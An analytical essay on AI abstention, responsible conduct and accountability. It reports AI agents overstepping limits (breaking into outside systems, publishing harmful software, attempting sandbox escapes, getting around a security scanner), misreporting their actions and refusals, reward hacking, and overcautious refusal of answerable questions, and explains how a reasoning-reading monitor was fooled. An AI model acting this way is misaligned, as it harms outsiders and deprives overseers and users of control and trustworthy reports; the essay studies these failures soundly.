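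Lowering coverage usually lowers risk too, and a user has to decide how far to lower it. With a language model, the obvious way is to state a confidence threshold in the instructions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to answer only if they were more than a given percentage confident. At a threshold of 100%, a model should never answer, but only 13 of the 20 wordings tested on Gemma 3 27B made it abstain more than 80% of the time. Users therefore have to test whether a model follows a threshold written in words.

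A threshold can also be too strict. Suppose a model gets 55% of four-option test questions right when it has to choose an answer. When it may abstain, it declines 96% of the questions and gets 98% of the rest right.

Out of 1,000 questions, the model answers 550 correctly and 450 incorrectly under the first policy. Under the second, it answers about 39 correctly and one incorrectly. If declining to answer does no harm, the second policy is better when a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good. But a policy between the two would probably be better still. If the model either can answer a question reliably or guesses blindly among the four options, a score of 55% means that it can reliably answer 40% of the questions, roughly ten times as many as it answers under the second policy.

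### Language models that answer too much or too little

In 2025 the main worry was that language models rarely declined to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight stated. Others have false premises, no known answer or an answer that has changed since training. The datasets also include answerable questions. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention.

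Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. They also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average, even on mathematics and science questions. They sometimes expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers in training encourages models to give an answer. An instruction describing when to abstain helped considerably. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signals that distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, even though the models fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

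The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the judge agreed with people on only 88% of a checked sample. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that the benchmark also doesn't separate questions without an answer from questions that are too hard for the model. A model that declines a solvable mathematics problem that is too hard for it loses credit, although it has recognised its limit. Tests with made-up things come closer to covering questions that are too hard for the model. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, and reports that a model's behaviour on them reliably indicates its behaviour on rare real ones.

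By late 2026, some leading models declined to answer very often. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering".

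When the correct answer was available, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Claude models 36–49% and ChatGPT Astra 63%. All eight models ran at high reasoning effort, so extensive reasoning no longer means that a model is reluctant to abstain. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

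Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false, which is harsh. A model that has never encountered the finding is right to decline, and removing an answer it would not have recognised gives it no further reason to decline. The small increase may therefore reflect ignorance of Arctic research as well as insensitivity to missing answers.

*EarthRecord* (2026) provides clearer evidence of excessive caution, because the models could look up what they needed. Agents used satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. Declining to answer was correct for the 12 questions with insufficient evidence, but counted as a mistake for the recognition questions.

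| Model | Recognition questions declined | Share of those where the agent viewed no image | Correctly declined, out of 36 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | – | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 11% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.6% | 80% | 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.7% | 86% | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.8% | 95% | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42.9% | 98% | 36 |

The three most cautious models typically gave up after two or three tool calls, but made five to ten in the runs where they answered. They stopped too early to have reached the limit of their competence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol declined almost as reliably when they should have, and refused unnecessarily far less often. Only 12 questions had insufficient evidence, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

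### Agents that stop too late

Recognising the limits of competence is harder for agents because they can change things before discovering a reason to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for one detail that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing tool or conflicting records. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the normal task and declines the altered one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

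The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs of normal and altered tasks right. On average, the models handled 80.6% of normal tasks correctly but only 59.1% of altered ones. Models that succeeded on a normal task were no more likely to decline its altered version and, if anything, were slightly less likely to. They did worst when evidence conflicted, with 28% of pairs right, and best when tools were missing, with 67%. They were no more careful when their actions would change something than when they only had to write a report. A language model generated the tasks, each model attempted them once, and the study predates GPT-6, so the ranking may no longer hold.

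The altered tasks ended in four ways:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent held back and explained why.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead.
- In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but did not clearly decline either.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have refused.

In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left the customer with no flight. When the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the evidence, so better detection alone would not have prevented them. An agent that checks for a new seat before cancelling the old one is safer even if it is no better at spotting contradictions.

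Robots make similar mistakes. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models that interpret images 6,069 instructions for a robot. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. More reasoning effort made models in the GPT-5.4 family abstain less, as it did with the older models in AbstentionBench.

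### What happens to the case afterwards

A system that abstains needs either a person who can take over or a fallback, a simpler or safer mode it enters when it can't continue normally. *Techniques for Reliable, Safe and Robust AI Applications* (König, Copado and colleagues) gives the examples of a medical system that asks for a clinician's opinion and a self-driving car that switches to a safe alternative. The fallback must be safe in the new conditions. Stopping isn't always safe, as San Francisco's stalled driverless cars show.

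A handover can come too late for the person to act. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second detects fog 100 metres ahead and asks the driver to take over. The car will reach the fog in four seconds. If the driver has been reading and needs eight seconds to understand the road, the car will already be 100 metres into the fog. The car therefore has to slow down while it waits, or ask earlier and accept more false alarms. An agent that works with documents may have no such deadline, but it should hand over before the first irreversible step. It should also state what it has done and why it stopped, since an agent that stops without saying so leaves the user believing that the task is complete.

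The people who receive the cases a model refers can also be overloaded. Suppose the model refers 200 of 1,000 cases, including 90 of the 100 it would get wrong. If a doctor gets 10% of the 200 wrong, the total falls from 100 errors to 30, with 20 from the doctor and 10 from the model. At two minutes each, the 200 cases take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If a new camera makes the model refer 600 cases, the doctor has only 40 seconds for each in the same working day. If the rush caused the doctor to get 90 wrong, there would be no reduction in errors, even if the model still made only 10 on the cases it kept. The doctor's usual accuracy may also be too optimistic a guide, because a good abstention system refers the hardest cases.

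Excessive caution makes overload more likely. If nearly all the cases an expert receives are easy, the expert may start approving them without checking them properly, or the company may switch off the warnings. Either would remove the protection when an unknown condition makes it necessary. Raising the confidence limit for every task is a crude way to reduce errors, because the harm an error causes varies between tasks. The *EarthRecord* results suggest that requiring an agent to look at the available evidence before it may decline is an easier improvement in some cases.

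### People who receive bad advice

When a system fails to recognise its limits, the last protection is often a person who is expected to notice that its advice has become bad. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposed a stress test for this ability. It measures how well people perform before the advice gets worse, how far their performance falls, and how much it recovers. Liu applied these measures to data from five earlier experiments with 1,074 participants.

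In the chess experiment, players chose a move, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the quality of the suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 rounds. The share of good final moves dropped from 69.6% in the ten rounds before the change to 20.8% in the next five, then rose to 32.8% in the last five. Liu's score is the average share of earlier performance that people keep:

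(20.8 ÷ 69.6 + 32.8 ÷ 69.6) ÷ 2 = 0.385

The players' own first choices did not get noticeably worse, so the loss came from following the advice. Of the 48 players whose earlier performance was high enough to score individually, four recovered to at least 90% of that level. Ten rounds is a short time to recover, and a drop from 80% to 20% is more drastic than many real failures. A gradual decline might do less damage at first but be harder to notice.

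Experts were better at resisting wrong advice, but they were also less likely to accept correct advice. In two other experiments, people gave an answer, saw advice that was sometimes misleading, and could then change their answer. When the advice was misleading, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0% among people judging art, and from 51.0% to 43.9% among people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. The dermatology group kept 85% of their correct first answers when the advice was wrong, compared with 67% in the art group. But when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they accepted the advice 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art group. The tasks and participants differed, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

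Teaching people to judge their own ability did not protect them from the AI system's errors either. In a logical reasoning experiment, a tutorial reduced the average error in self-assessment from 1.67 to 1.14 among participants who had misjudged themselves, but their accuracy when the AI system was wrong hardly changed.

The five experiments show that having a person check a system's output is a weak substitute for abstention if the system keeps giving confident advice. They don't show how well handovers work, because none had people take over from a system that had announced its limits. Liu recommends testing different interfaces under the same decline in advice quality and reporting how people perform with both good and bad advice. Otherwise, an interface that merely discouraged people from using the system would appear to make them more resilient. In the art experiment, the participants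 who best resisted misleading advice also tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

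## Responsible conduct: why a capable system may still act badly

An agent that notices a problem still has to act on it. In the AgentAbstain tests, seven models pointed out contradictory rebooking instructions only after cancelling the customer's flight. Responsible conduct means a system stays within its authority, limits harm, and stops, asks or reports when unsure.

### Testing conduct without deciding whether an AI is a moral agent

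Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be a moral agent, something that can deserve praise or blame. Testers can check how a system behaved without settling that question, just as a bank doesn't need a theory of free will to find out whether a clerk approved loans above her limit. For example, if a company asks an AI agent to clear old files from a shared drive, testers can check a log of the agent's actions.

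| Behaviour | What the tester compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within authority | The agent's actions and its permissions | It deletes files in another team's folder |
| Preferring reversible steps | The action it took and the alternatives it had | It erases files for good when it could have moved them to a recycle bin |
| Stopping or asking when unsure | The point where the instructions became unclear and what it did next | It guesses which of two folders called "Archive" the user meant |
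| Reporting truthfully | The agent's report and the log | It reports 300 deleted files when the log shows 340 |

The tester doesn't need to know what the agent intended. Testers still have to use judgement, and two of them may disagree about when an agent should have been unsure. The first check also works only if someone has set out the permissions, which people often forget to do.

### The argument from accuracy

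The call for papers of a software engineering workshop, RSSR 2026's *The International Workshop on Resilience for Safe, Secure and Responsible Systems*, describes systems that are "accurate, yet fail to be norm-compliant", meaning that they break laws or ethical standards. It asserts this without much argument, but one can reconstruct a case for it from four premises:

1. Accuracy is an average over a given set of cases, so it doesn't cover other cases.
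2. Accuracy counts errors without considering how severe they are.
3. Accuracy concerns results, and doesn't show whether the system had permission for the actions that produced them.
4. A system's competence can carry over to new conditions when the goal its developers intended does not.

The first premise is true but proves little here, because a test of conduct also covers only the cases its designers included. Unfamiliar conditions are therefore a problem for both kinds of test.

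### One error that costs a million dollars

The second premise is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose two agents, A and B, each carry out 10,000 actions. Every error costs $10, except for one of Agent B's.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99.9% |
| Total cost of errors | $1,000 | $1,000,090 |
| Average cost per action | $0.10 | $100.01 |

Agent B makes a tenth as many errors but costs about 1,000 times as much. A company that chose by accuracy would choose B.

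Comparing costs instead would probably mislead the company if the trial were short. If B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making its expensive error on each action, there is about a 90% chance that the error won't occur in a trial of 1,000 actions (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). B would then probably look better on both accuracy and cost.

B's small errors cost $0.009 per action and A's cost $0.10, so B saves $0.091 per action before counting the million-dollar error. B is therefore the better choice only if that error happens less than once in about 11 million actions. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 33 million actions without such an error.

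A rule about conduct takes much less work to check. If B needs a person's approval for any payment above $1,000, a tester can confirm in an afternoon that the limit works, without estimating a tiny probability. But the limit protects the company only against large payments, and B might lose a million dollars in some other way.

### Correct results without permission

Suppose a company asks two agents for a supplier's bank details. One finds them in the company's own records. The other logs in to the supplier's account with a password it found in an email. Both return the correct number, so both get full marks for accuracy. A more detailed answer key would not distinguish them, so the tester has to look at how each agent got the answer and what it had permission to do.

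Checking actions one at a time may not be enough either. OpenAI describes a model in internal use that took a series of steps to get around a security scanner and openly stated that it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but the sequence could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions.

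### The coin at the end of the level

The fourth premise describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level.

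The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it often used that skill to reach the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin.

Scores on the training levels could not have revealed this, because the agent earned the same reward there whether its goal was to reach the coin or to reach the right-hand end. This is another case of underspecification, this time of goals. The agent failed less often when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. But a developer can use that remedy only after realising that the training levels don't distinguish the two goals.

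CoinRun is a simple game, and its agent had to infer the goal from rewards alone. A current language model receives its goal in words, so a user can ask it to fetch the coin. However, people rarely state everything the model should avoid while pursuing the goal.

### Security exercises that reached real computers

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each happened during an exercise in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't state which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run, without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products.

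| Model | What its written reasoning said about its surroundings | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a company's database | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | They were a copy of the whole internet | Broke into an outside system | It realised that the target was real and stopped |
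| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded a company's user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | Entered an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July and described them as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and the company inferred that they believed it. In September it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. This is a good practical reason to define responsible conduct by a system's actions.

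### The evidence that the models discounted

The models had plenty of signs that they had reached real systems. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79% to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest was real.

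The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the copies were answering a direct question and the original model was not. But that difference doesn't explain the 72%. At one point the model noted that a website's protection against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet, and that if it was real, publishing its software there would be wrong. One step later it decided that it was probably in a simulation.

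More evidence that the network was real hardly changed the model's behavior. The researchers reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the software and added such evidence. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took prohibited steps about 45% of the time. It stopped publishing by the original route only when a line stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of reruns.

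Instructions also lost their effect quickly. When the researchers inserted a reminder not to touch any system the task didn't name, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing in its context. If three more turns of its own work followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, but it misread the results. It eventually decided to stop, though this may have been luck, since it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns.

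Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a company with almost the same name as the fictional one and recognised that it was real, but assumed it was a permitted target because the exercise network could reach it. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

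In reruns, Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's systems in about 69% of cases without extra proof that the company was real and 67% with it. A notice from the company forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were browsing or other actions that changed nothing. An explicit ban in the instructions cut it to zero. For this model, permission mattered far more than whether the target was real, but nobody had originally told it whether access was allowed.

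The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 shows that responsible conduct can also depend on the harness. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it. The command for ending the task didn't work because of another set-up mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times before breaking into somebody else's machine.

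### How Anthropic judged the models

Anthropic identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. The company considered Mythos 5 the most worrying case, but found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or hidden evidence of its actions.

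Mythos 5 was somewhat less open when questioned. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which is valuable because a company has an interest in its own models being assessed favourably.

In these incidents, the models kept pursuing the goal they had been given but failed to respect limits that the exercise's designers had taken for granted, so this was not goal misgeneralisation in the CoinRun sense. However, one possible cause resembles CoinRun, because it involves an assumption that was reliable in training. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use mock websites and applications, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation during those tasks is right. Anthropic thinks its models may therefore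 lean towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain.

The evidence for this cause is limited. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes included reckless or dishonest behaviour that the model excused because the setting was simulated. This behaviour became less frequent during training in the kinds of tasks where it occurred, so the training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic found no single root cause.

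Conduct tests before release had not predicted the incidents. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Conduct tests can therefore miss unfamiliar conditions just as accuracy tests do, which confirms that the first premise is a weak argument for separate conduct tests.

During use, a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions would have flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. With the internal research model, however, the monitor recognised the harm only because the model had described it. A sensible monitor would therefore check the actions both with and without the model's explanation.

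### Whether good conduct carries over to unfamiliar settings

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations to see how widespread the problem was. One imitated the Mythos 5 exercise, and Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Another used ordinary technical work, such as software engineering, and Anthropic counted attempts to escape the sandbox, the environment that limits what a program can reach.

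| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Good conduct on one test did not reliably predict good conduct on the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. The second column shows that the behaviour isn't limited to hacking exercises. Anthropic considers the faults unlikely to appear in ordinary use, and the table doesn't contradict this, because the researchers designed the situations to tempt the models.

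These rates are also hard to interpret because, in every run with a severely harmful act, the model had correctly written that its situation was fake in some way. A model might behave better in a real setting, but the original incidents show that it may not recognise one.

Bad behavior learned in training can carry over to quite different situations. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In a simplified imitation of an earlier attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The eight models in the table never did.

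Good behavior learned in training can also carry over to new situations. Anthropic trains models on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The researchers continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more of these and similar tasks. They then tested it for biased reasoning in situations outside its training, and another model graded the answers from 1 (best) to 10.

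| Version | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Half-trained Mythos 5 | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| Same starting point, with more training of this kind | 2.8 |

The improvement is encouraging because the researchers didn't have to anticipate each test situation. But 2.8 is still above 1, and the same company designed both the training and the tests. Conduct learned in training evidently carries over to some new situations, but a developer can't assume that it will carry over to any particular one.

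### A model withheld because of its conduct

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release mainly because of how the model behaved. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. It had got worse in two areas, which match two rows of the table on the shared drive:

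- It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken.
- It pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI shelved a new AI model that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI treated conduct as a separate condition for release, so greater ability could not make up for worse behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues also kept safety separate by leaving it out of their average reliability score.

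A single cancelled release doesn't show how strict the standard is, and a company that sets its own standard can lower it. OpenAI has at least proposed applying such checks earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases like those used in aviation.

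### Would a better loss function be enough?

A machine learning engineer might object that this argument applies only to crude scoring. On this view, if developers put the right penalties into the loss that training minimises, including a large one for unauthorised actions, a low loss would mean responsible conduct and nobody would need a separate requirement.

The objection works against the second premise, because average cost ranks the two agents in the payment example correctly once the data include the expensive error. It also works partly against the third, because Anthropic's impossible tasks put respect for limits into the reward, and they helped.

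It doesn't deal with the fourth. A loss function can only compare behaviour on the cases it is applied to. In CoinRun, both goals would have had the same loss on every level with the coin at the far right, however carefully the designers had set the penalty for missing it. Somebody also has to think of each harm before they can penalize it. The designers of the security exercise would surely have set a large penalty for breaking into a stranger's database, but they believed that the model couldn't reach one.

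The objection also changes the meaning of "accuracy", which ordinarily is the share of cases a system gets right. An engineer who wants the score to include severity, permission and honest reporting agrees that ordinary accuracy is not enough, and disagrees only about whether to combine these requirements or keep them separate. A combined score lets good performance in one area offset bad conduct in another, unless the penalty for bad conduct is so large that it works as a separate rule.

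### Do more capable models break fewer rules?

There is some evidence that conduct improves as models become more capable, so the problem might go away as models improve. In the Rabanser study, recent models broke fewer rules than older ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Anthropic's two newest models in the assessment, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had the lowest scores for biased reasoning.

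The trend has serious exceptions. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor and behaved worse. In Anthropic's imitation of the security exercise, the rate of severe harm rose from 22% for Opus 4.7 to 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5, then fell to 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes improvements to changes in training, such as removing tasks that rewarded cheating, rather than to capability itself. If so, conduct improves when developers work on it, and they need to test it separately from capability to know whether their work has succeeded.

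Capability also increases the damage that a badly behaved system can do. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, most of them in an attempt to get its software published. It tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number and briefly tried to obtain money to pay for one. A weaker model would probably have given up, but the persistence that makes an agent useful on long tasks let this one get much further than it should have.

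### The price of caution

Careful systems take more of their users' time, and this can influence what developers release. Anthropic already had a few of its impossible tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It trained one version with the tasks and one without them, and the second version's training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version scored slightly worse on conduct, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version. It now thinks that the tasks were not a major cause of laziness and that leaving them out was a mistake.

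Safeguards that block dangerous actions can also block legitimate work. The safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's newer public products would have stopped the three incidents the company disclosed in July. They flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each incident, including many from before the model reached the internet, when it was doing what the exercise required. Anthropic leaves these safeguards out of security tests because they would block so much of the intended work.

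The objection is right that a system shouldn't be equally careful about everything. Suppose having a person approve an action costs $2 of their time. By the same rule as for passing a photograph to a doctor, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a $10 error is above 20%, or if the chance of a million-dollar error is above 1 in 500,000.

If 50 of an agent's 10,000 actions could cause a million-dollar loss, asking a person about those 50 costs $100, while asking about all 10,000 costs $20,000. Asking about all of them could also be less safe, because so many requests would probably make the person less attentive. The 50 are hard to pick out, but permanent deletions, large payments and anything that affects outsiders are good candidates, and an agent can often recognise these even when it can't estimate the chance of an error.

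Some forms of caution are easy to add. Anthropic reran the internal research model with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, as long as it gave a valid reason. In reruns that started when the model discovered that its original target was down, it gave up within four turns every time. In the real run, it had gone on from that point to attack an outsider. In reruns that started later, while it was debating whether its surroundings were real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of cases. The instruction might cause problems in other work, because an agent that is allowed to give up may do so too soon, like the agents in the satellite image test that declined questions without looking at any pictures.

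## Accountability: who answers for failures nobody foresaw

An AI system will sometimes harm people, even if its developers have trained it well to stop and ask, and it can't compensate them. The duty to explain, correct and make good the harm therefore falls on people and organisations. This accountability is hardest to assign when the harm arises under conditions nobody foresaw, as in the following invented accident.

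A company makes delivery robots that learn how to brake. After each stop, a robot records what the pavement looked like and how far it rolled, then drives faster on surfaces where it has stopped quickly. A supermarket runs twenty of these robots, and one employee watches them all on a screen. After a few weeks, one robot has learned to drive on pale surfaces at its top speed of 3 metres per second, because every pale surface so far has been dry concrete. One evening it reaches a pavement that firefighters have covered in white foam. It would stop in 0.7 metres on concrete, but it needs 4.6 metres here if the foam is as slippery as ice. It slides into a pedestrian and breaks her ankle. Neither the maker nor the supermarket had ever seen a robot on foam.

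### What "responsible" can mean

People who ask who is responsible for the broken ankle may be asking different questions.

| Sense | Question | Answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What brought the injury about? | The learned rule about pale surfaces, the foam, the firefighters who sprayed it, the supermarket's decision to use robots |
| Moral | Does anyone deserve blame? | Only somebody who acted wrongly, for instance by ignoring a warning |
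| Legal | Who must pay, repair or stop? | Possibly the maker or the supermarket, with or without fault |

The firefighters helped cause the injury, but nobody would blame them. Under strict liability, a company can also owe compensation when nobody in it deserves blame.

Answerability also differs from blame. A person is answerable if others can fairly demand an explanation from them. The maker's chief engineer should explain why the robots are allowed to raise their own speed. If she gives good reasons, she has answered for the decision and deserves no blame. A company that refuses to explain has failed to be accountable, even if it did nothing wrong before the accident.

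### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that nobody may be to blame for what a learning machine does. It starts from the usual rule for ordinary products, which is that whoever had control is responsible. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

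The argument that these rules fail for learning machines has four main premises:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so its maker can't predict everything it will do or check everything it has learned.
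3. The user can't take over this control, because the machine is too fast, has too many variables or has information that the user lacks.
4. Learning by trial and error involves mistakes, so the maker can't remove all the mistakes without removing the learning.

If these premises are true, nobody can justly be blamed for some harms. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap, and adds that society can't realistically give up such machines.

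One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimize the average waiting time, but not that it will come for this passenger. Matthias also argues that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts performing almost perfectly, doesn't settle who is responsible, because it doesn't rule out any particular error.

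Technology has changed since 2004 in ways that affect the second and third premises. Matthias worried that a machine would act out of its creator's sight, so the creator might discover a fault only much later. The maker of a connected robot can now monitor it, update it and switch it off remotely, and many language models keep their weights fixed while people use them. But even a fixed model is too complex for anyone to check completely, and agents often work faster than people can follow. Makers of current systems have therefore lost more of their ability to predict what those systems will do than of their ability to control them.

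### Deploying a system despite known ignorance

The robot's maker didn't foresee the foam, but it knew that its robots would meet surfaces it hadn't tested, and it chose to sell them anyway. People blame a drunk driver for deciding to drink and drive, even if the driver couldn't have avoided the crash at the moment it happened.

Matthias partly accepts this. In footnotes, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers, and he describes using an error-prone medical system as a decision by society as a whole to accept the risk. He treats both as separate from responsibility for a particular error.

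This reply needs a test for when the decision to deploy is wrong. Learned Hand, an American judge, proposed one in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

The maker doesn't have to know about foam to use this test, because the probability can cover untested surfaces as a group, and logs can provide a rough estimate. Suppose 40 trips in 10,000 meet a surface that is new to the robot, 1% of those end in a collision, and a collision costs £20,000 on average. The expected harm per trip is

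0.004 × 0.01 × £20,000 = £0.80

Halving the robot's top speed reduces its stopping distance to a quarter. If it also reduces these collisions to a quarter, it prevents £0.60 of harm per trip. If going slower costs £0.50 a trip, the maker was negligent not to lower the speed, even though nobody had thought of foam. At £0.70 a trip, keeping the speed was reasonable by this test, and nobody is at fault for the pedestrian's broken ankle.

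The reply therefore narrows the gap without closing it. Another problem is that Hand's test lets savings for the supermarket's customers outweigh injuries to strangers on the pavement. That is one reason to make somebody compensate the pedestrian even if keeping the speed was the right decision.

### Answering for what one did not control

People often answer for things they didn't control. If a van driver carelessly injures a cyclist during a delivery, the employer usually has to pay, however carefully it chose and trained the driver. The employer profits from the deliveries, can buy insurance, and is well placed to prevent the next accident. The same reasons apply to the maker of the robots, which can add £0.80 to the price of each trip, while the pedestrian would have to pay £20,000 herself.

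Matthias might object that this is the injustice to avoid, because it holds people responsible for something beyond their control. The objection is strong against punishment but much weaker against compensation. Imprisoning an engineer over the foam would plainly be unfair, but a company can pay for an injury without admitting that it did anything wrong. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, and so moves too quickly from "nobody deserves blame" to "nobody can be liable".

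Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. A simpler objection is that an accident without a culprit doesn't necessarily leave a gap. Matthias describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. It isn't obvious why the robot on the foam should be more troubling.

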